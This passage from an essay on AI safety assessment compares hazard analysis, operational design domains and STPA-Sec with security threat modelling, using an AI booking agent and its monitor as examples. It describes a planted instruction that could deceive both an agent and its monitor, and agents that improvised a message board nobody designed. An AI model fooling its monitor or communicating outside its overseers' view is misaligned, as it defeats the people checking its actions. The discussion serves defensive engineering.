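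Failure rates are also a problem. Khlaaf explains that methods such as failure modes and effects analysis suit hardware because its parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning the same flaw causes the same failure whenever the right conditions occur. For a language model, those conditions include what users type, so its failure rate can change when it gets new users. Developers may also replace the model after a few months.

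The example of the two sensors also applies to AI agents. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in one of 1,000 tasks, and a monitor model misses one harmful action in 1,000. The developer can expect one undetected harmful action in a million tasks only if the failures are independent. Two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and an attacker may be able to write one instruction that deceives both. The developer would need to measure how often the monitor fails when the agent has already failed.

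General-purpose models also lack a fixed specification, because customers use them for everything from poetry to medical advice. To address this, Khlaaf borrows the "operational design domain" from automated driving, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so its maker has to state the conditions in which it may operate. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular type of aircraft rather than aircraft in general.

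For an AI system, the description would cover its application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could occur, the groups who might suffer discrimination, and the assets at stake. Assessors check combinations of these for hazards. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer detection model trained on too few images of darker skin, which might miss cancers in some patients even though it performs well on average. Assessors rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, choose ways to reduce it, then rate it again.

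This would make the booking agent much easier to assess than the general model behind it. The firm could limit the agent to viewing and changing a logged-in customer's bookings, then test it under those conditions. It could also use STPA-Sec, which doesn't require a list of the model's parts. Analysts would start with possible failures, such as the agent deleting a booking nobody asked it to delete, failing to cancel one when a customer asks, acting before the customer confirms, or continuing to delete after it has removed the right record. They would then look for the causes of each, from a misunderstanding to a planted instruction.

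Analysing accidents and attacks together works less well for a model that can find new ways to act, because analysts have to diagram the system's controls and connections in advance. The agents that OpenAI tested in 2026 improvised a message board to communicate, which no diagram of the intended system would have included. An operational design domain has a similar weakness, because it states where a model should operate but doesn't keep the model there.

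### The security objection

Khlaaf would put threat models inside a broader safety assessment, since a threat can be a kind of hazard. Many harms from AI involve no attacker, as when the skin cancer model misses a tumour. Khlaaf also objects that the scores security practitioners use to rank weaknesses are subjective.

A security practitioner could reply that the safety assessment has the same trouble with numbers, because it needs a likelihood for every hazard. Johnson and Kelly note that likelihoods are harder to estimate for attacks than for accidents. Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating them for AI systems is an unsolved problem and leaves it to further research. An assessor with no data on an attack may rate it "improbable", which lowers its priority. Security practitioners instead tend to choose an attacker to plan for, as in the example of the stolen model weights, and ask what that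 attacker could do.

Some security losses also fit poorly into a safety assessment. Khlaaf's list of assets includes data and the confidentiality of the system, so an assessor could consider a theft. But stolen model weights may harm nobody for months, and the eventual harm may come from running the model on a thief's computers, outside the conditions the developer assessed. Security staff would want to prevent the theft without first showing who would get hurt.

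Regulators and customers need a clear argument that a system is safe, but Johnson and Kelly warn that attackers can use such an argument to find the system's weaknesses. Attackers who read a full account of an AI developer's safeguards might learn which behaviour its monitor detects and which it misses.

Khlaaf is right that an assessment should begin with the harm an AI system could do, because a threat model alone would leave out most accidents. But the security objections are good reasons for the security team to keep its own threat model and update it when attackers change their methods. AI developers could then connect the assessment and the threat model as Johnson and Kelly propose. OpenAI now sends serious alerts to both security and research staff, which creates one such connection, but only after something has gone wrong. The teams could make an equally simple connection during design.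 If the security team found a prompt that deceived both an agent and its monitor, it could, without circulating the prompt, tell the safety team to stop treating the two as independent.
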